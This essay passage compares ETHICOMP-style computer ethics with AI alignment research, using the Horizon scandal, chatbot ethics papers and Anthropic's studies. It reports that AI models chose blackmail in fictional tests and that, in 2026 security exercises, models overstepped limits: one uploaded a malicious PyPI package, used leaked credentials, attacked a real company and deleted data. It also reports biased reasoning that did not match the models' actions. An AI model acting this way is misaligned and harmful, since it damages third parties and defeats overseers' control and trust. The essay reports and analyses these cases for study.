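A bug alone could not have led to these convictions. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided it. For years the Post Office denied that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, but the High Court found in 2019 that they could. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned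 hundreds more convictions in 2024.

Rogerson first came to computer ethics out of concern about failed systems, and Horizon is one. In the description of his Lisbon panel on AI, in ETHICOMP's *Program for Wednesday, September 17th* (2025), he calls for an understanding of how bad practice leads to bad systems. On this view, explaining Horizon's failure means looking at the managers who trusted it over hundreds of subpostmasters, and the lawyers who withheld evidence, as much as at the programmers.

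The Horizon case also counts against parts of the earlier papers. De Laat's advice to limit public access depends on having an overseer who is willing to look, and the subpostmasters had none for years. Kukita's proposal was about autonomous systems and would not strictly apply to Horizon. But somebody must still decide when an accident is nobody's fault, which means asking who is to blame, and the Post Office wrongly blamed subpostmasters for years.

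The lesson may carry over only partly to AI. An expert with the right records could find a bug in Horizon and show which transaction it had corrupted. A large neural network may have no single fault to find, so honest managers and full disclosure might not be enough to clear an innocent person.

### Chatbots, literacy and consciousness

By 2025 the machines in ETHICOMP papers were typically chatbots, and the typical concern was their effect on the user's mind. O'Neill's paper in Lisbon dealt with how chatbots could change human morality. Kukita had recommended that people deliberately revise their idea of responsibility, whereas chatbots could change moral ideas without anyone choosing the change. Some of these changes might be improvements, and they would be hard to attribute to chatbots because schools, films and friends also change people's moral views.

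Another Lisbon paper described a project to study this influence and explain it to the public. Its authors planned interviews and user studies on how chatbots affect people's ethical decisions. One of their concerns is "moral deskilling", in which people who hand over their moral decisions gradually lose the ability to make them. They also planned a play in Germany based on the findings, followed by a survey and interviews with the audience to see whether theatre promotes AI literacy. Without a test beforehand, the answers can show what people thought they had learned but not how much they did learn.

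Teachers at the conference were more inclined to use chatbots. In one computer ethics course, students completed one assignment by themselves, one entirely with AI and one with a mixture of the two. A hundred students took a survey afterwards, and 62.79% were satisfied with the arrangement. Some students probably skipped that question, since 62.79% is impossible with exactly 100 answers but matches 54 out of 86. The students still worried about academic integrity and false statements by the AI. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show which assignment taught them the most.

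Bassi and Pagallo argued in Lisbon that poor AI literacy could open a harsher digital divide than that of the 1990s. The earlier divide was largely about who had a computer and a connection, and people without them missed out on the benefits. The new one is likely to be worse because people who have never used AI can still be turned down for a job by it, and may not know how to challenge the result.

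However, a chatbot is much easier to use than a computer was in the 1990s. It accepts ordinary language, and many people can use one for free on a phone they already own. Bassi and Pagallo's warning is therefore more convincing if literacy means being able to judge and contest what AI produces than if it means being able to use it. Teaching people to contest decisions also achieves little unless some institution has to consider their objections, as the subpostmasters discovered.

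Walther and Gerdes argued that AI consciousness is not feasible. An earlier ETHICOMP paper, "Language Matters - Words Matter" (2017), had already criticised AI researchers for attributing human capacities to machines, and repeated the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1972 plea that computer professionals be modest in their claims. Anne Gerdes's own papers follow the conference's changing interests quite closely, from robots in science fiction in 2015 to cyborgs in 2017 and AI in 2025.

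Functionalists such as Dennett make the most serious case against Walther and Gerdes's conclusion. They hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. If they are right, the shortcomings of present chatbots are poor evidence about what later machines could be. There is also no agreed test for consciousness, so a firm denial of machine consciousness is about as hard to support as a firm claim of it.

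The answer would affect several of the earlier arguments. Most of the people in the 2018 survey who discussed rights for robots thought that such rights depended on sentience, so they would presumably deny them to a machine that could never be conscious. Kukita's case against blaming machines, which relies on the assumption that they cannot feel guilt, would also be stronger if they could never be conscious. Richardson's argument would be unaffected, because she already assumes that the robot feels nothing.

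## How ETHICOMP's approach compares with AI safety and alignment

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. ETHICOMP's speakers more often examine how people are using AI than what a system might do, which tends to be the focus of alignment researchers.

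### Two readings of Norbert Wiener

Both groups look back to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Bynum, one of ETHICOMP's founders, also credits him with founding computer ethics. Bynum's encyclopedia entry *Computer and Information Ethics* traces the subject to Wiener's work on anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War and to his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Bynum presents Wiener mainly as a social thinker who worried about what automatic factories would do to employment and proposed principles of justice, including freedom, equality and benevolence, for judging how new machines affected people.

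Alignment researchers usually cite a later text, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. In it he discusses a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, and argues that such machines may act too fast for anyone to correct them. He also imagines a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while ruining the country. Wiener therefore argues that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) and concludes that engineers should build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

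*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, presents the alignment problem as a refinement of the old fear that creations will turn on their makers, as in *Frankenstein*. Wiener preferred the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom floods the house by fetching water exactly as ordered, so the fault lies in the order rather than in any rebellion by the broom.

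That leaves room for ETHICOMP's concerns, because somebody gives the order. Wiener also writes "we", although people disagree about whose purposes count. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative part, which values to encode. He argues that the two are interrelated, and that the principles chosen should treat people fairly and win wide support among those who disagree about values. ETHICOMP's speakers have much more to contribute to the normative part than to the technical one.

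### Causes, victims, evidence and remedies

ETHICOMP papers usually trace harm to people and organisations. According to the abstract of a talk Minna Rantanen presented on the personal data economy, artefacts cannot be moral agents, and the people inside a company make its decisions (ETHICOMP, *Program for Friday, September 19th*, 2025). Alignment researchers, by contrast, look for causes in the machine. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated why Claude sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests. They concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, probably including science fiction about bad AIs.

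Some ETHICOMP papers concern a different kind of harm, which a machine causes by working as intended. Antonio Segura presented a study of recommendation engines, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Its hypothesis is that people who make fewer choices get worse at choosing, and then rely on the software even more. If so, even a perfectly obedient engine would have this effect. In Gabriel's terms, such an engine could match people's revealed preferences (what they actually choose) and still fail to serve their interests.

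The typical victim in an ETHICOMP paper is a person in an ordinary situation. One Lisbon paper, in ETHICOMP's *Program for Thursday, September 18th* (2025), is about software that predicts chronic lung disease from voice recordings and a sensor patch. Doctors may believe the prediction over the patient's own account, and those who disagree with it may struggle to defend their judgment. In the most extreme alignment scenarios, the victim is humanity. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe the concern as power-seeking intelligences that seize control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole.

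The contrast between ETHICOMP's approach and alignment research is more complicated than present harm against future harm, which is how people often summarise it. The lung disease paper describes injustices that may arise, and its abstract reports no patient who has suffered one. Some of the harm that alignment researchers study has already happened.

The two groups also collect different evidence. For a Lisbon paper on smart homes, researchers reviewed 48 peer-reviewed articles, derived eight preliminary categories of harm and asked a focus group of users what was missing. Kiyoshi Murata presented a 2023 survey of Japanese engineers, office employees and business students. In all three groups, most respondents thought a company should take up ethical initiatives as long as these did not damage its long-term profits. Such methods can uncover harms that no engineer thought to test for, though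 they can't show how common the harms are or what caused them. Alignment researchers run a model many times, change one thing and count what happens. That gives them better evidence about causes, but the situations are often artificial and the model is often a product their employer sells.

Murata and colleagues want companies to train ordinary employees in information ethics, appoint a chief ethics officer and continue ethical review after a system is in use. Other Lisbon papers call for new legal requirements, explanations that patients can understand, or a say for the people affected. Alignment researchers mostly work on better training, tests and automatic monitoring. The two sets of remedies are compatible and partly overlap. Anthropic, for instance, supports a coordinated, verifiable limit on the pace of AI development, which only institutions could bring about.

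### The charge of hype

Rogerson blamed the "AI HOB", short for "Hype, Obsession and Bandwagon", for "cooking up trouble for us all" (a hob is a stove top in British English) in the description of his opening panel in Lisbon, published by ETHICOMP. He argued that AI can serve good or harmful ends, with huge implications for society, yet governments and industry seem to pay this minimal attention. His example of hype and obsession was the worldwide excitement over the launch of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the reaction of its established rivals. The bandwagon was the rush of politicians and businesses to be associated with AI. He accused them of reacting to events instead of planning for them, and of following "self-centred political and commercial agendas rather than social responsibility".

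An alignment researcher could reply that misbehaviour by AI models has now been documented. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that disclosure and describes break-ins by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

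Older evidence is easier to challenge. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Rogerson might well call that hype. The models did produce the blackmail, but researchers had designed the scenario to elicit it. The 2026 break-ins are much stronger evidence because nobody designed them to make an impression.

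However, this reply leaves part of Rogerson's criticism unanswered. He was complaining about how leaders behave around AI, not claiming that AI was weak or harmless, and the panel description calls it a technology "growing at a meteoric pace". The series of break-ins during companies' own tests is at least as much evidence for his complaint as against it.

### One set of incidents, two analyses

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. In each, a Claude model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard security test in which it had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible.

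Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

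The assessment is mainly about why the models carried on. In July Anthropic had said that they appeared to believe they were in a simulation, because they had written this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation, which it said had put too much trust in the written reasoning. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

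Anthropic diagnosed biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way permits its next step, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no single cause in the training. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

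Experiments of this kind are a real advantage of alignment research. No inquiry into human wrongdoing can rerun the suspect with one clue changed.

ETHICOMP has not met since these incidents, so its analysis can only be extrapolated from earlier papers. A speaker in Rogerson's tradition would probably start with working practice, asking who was supposed to check that the exercises were cut off from the internet and why none of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Somebody decided it was acceptable for the runs to involve between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work without a human turn in between and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but the company's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August.

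The next questions would be about the victims and who is accountable to them. In Lisbon, Sabina Szymoniak presented a paper on AI in cybersecurity. According to its abstract in ETHICOMP's programme, responsibility for AI failures is still unclear, particularly for data breaches and financial losses. Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties. An ETHICOMP speaker would want to know who compensates them, and whether the people whose data the model downloaded have been told. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff. That is far more openness than the subpostmasters got from the Post Office, but the investigation still depends on an agreement with the company being investigated.

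A speaker might also object to the word "recklessness", since ETHICOMP papers have criticised AI researchers for describing machines in human terms. The objection has some merit, because such a word can shift blame from a company to its product. But the edited transcripts show a stable pattern of behaviour, and researchers need a name for it.

Anthropic accepts much of the institutional explanation. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and it has set new requirements for outside partners. It also holds that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail. This seems right, which is why neither analysis is enough alone. A closed network would have prevented the break-ins, but the models' tendencies would have gone undiscovered. The newer models are still not reliable enough to make a closed network unnecessary.

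### Interpretability and the measurement of ethics

Lisbon's track on interpretability and the measurement of ethics shares terms with alignment research but uses them differently. To an alignment researcher, interpretability usually means examining a model's internal activity to explain what it does. Anthropic used this method on the Mythos 5 transcript and found weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. In *Interpretability and the measurement of ethical foundations in artificial intelligence* (2026), the published version of a paper from the track, Houghton Torralba, Shu and colleagues connect interpretability with corporate social responsibility. They argue that combining it with ethics makes systems more transparent and accountable and ensures "profound alignment with human values and fundamental rights". They treat "alignment" as a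 goal for responsible organisations, and the abstract describes no procedure for testing whether a model has reached it.

The session had three other papers. Segura's, on recommendation engines, proposes a test of how recommendations affect people's ability to decide. Another, on people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia, reviews European law, finds that it largely ignores cognitive differences, and proposes a model of governance that includes design with the people affected and more representative data. The third, on official statistics, proposes ethical principles for statistical offices that use machine learning. None of the session's four abstracts reports an experiment on an AI system, though Segura's proposed test is the closest to an experiment of any kind.

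*Teaching Claude Why* consists almost entirely of experiments. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

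In their best training material, which was quite unlike the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice that follows Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. This worked as well as the best test-like training with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude revise each answer against the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

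An engineer can work out what to try next from these results, but not from the Lisbon abstracts. The results cover only the situations tested, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. The 2026 incidents support this caution. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5.

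However, the study takes the constitution as given, and ETHICOMP's questions apply to that assumption. Anthropic wrote the standard, trained the model on it and marked the results. The Lisbon paper on cognitive differences would have the people affected help set the standard. O'Neill's talk raises another problem, because the kind of advice that makes Claude better behaved may also change its users' morals. According to the abstract in ETHICOMP's programme, one way this happens is through deference, in which people accept a moral view because the chatbot stated it. Better advice could make people more willing to defer.

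### How separate the fields are

The division already existed when Perry (2017) observed, in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, that discussion of aligning AI with human values had so far been mainly among technical researchers, although the problem extended to nearly every part of human life.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research in *Mind the Gap!* (2025). They analysed 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. That figure is less striking if one field is much larger, since random pairing would keep 68% of pairs within a field if four fifths of the authors worked in the same one. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields,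 which suggests that contact depends on a small number of people. Co-authorship data also leave out researchers who read and use each other's work without writing together.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. They also argued that equating safety with existential risk drives away people who could contribute. By their account, much safety research is closer to ETHICOMP's concerns than scenarios of machine takeover suggest.

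Neither study shows how ETHICOMP fits in. ETHICOMP is not a machine learning conference, so it falls outside Roytburg and Miller's sample. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by risk and method rather than by conference.

ETHICOMP's vocabulary suggests that its approach is far from that of AI safety and alignment. No title in the 2024 proceedings or the 2025 *Program* contains "alignment", "superintelligence" or "existential risk". Where "alignment" appears in the Lisbon abstracts, it generally has its everyday sense, as in a company's alignment with the EU's AI Act. There has been some contact, however. Friedman and colleagues' outline for their 2020 panel on value sensitive design cites a chapter on intelligent agents from the book *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. *Embedding Values in AI by Design* (Ziouvelou, Karkaletsis and Giouvanopoulou, 2024) offers a framework for a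 task that alignment researchers would recognise, and Ziouvelou later sat on Rogerson's panel.

The clearest exception is *Towards an Aimless Existence* (Laaksoharju and Kavathatzopoulos, 2024), a dialogue between two researchers at Uppsala University. It cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and lists "existential threat" and "alignment problem" among its keywords, though the phrase "alignment problem" doesn't appear in the abstract. The two researchers set aside all-powerful AI as less relevant than what weak but effective AI might do to people. Kavathatzopoulos argues that such AI could threaten humanity by satisfying every need, so that people stop practising how to reason. Laaksoharju replies that people don't need goals in order to think, that they will find new ways to compete, and that strong AI is "a pipe dream".

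They also question whether opaque software means a loss of control. They point out that most drivers don't understand their cars, and that this does little harm as long as the cars behave predictably. Alignment researchers would agree that predictability matters but doubt that AI is predictable enough. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release, but none of the tests combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet in an exercise that had no permitted solution.
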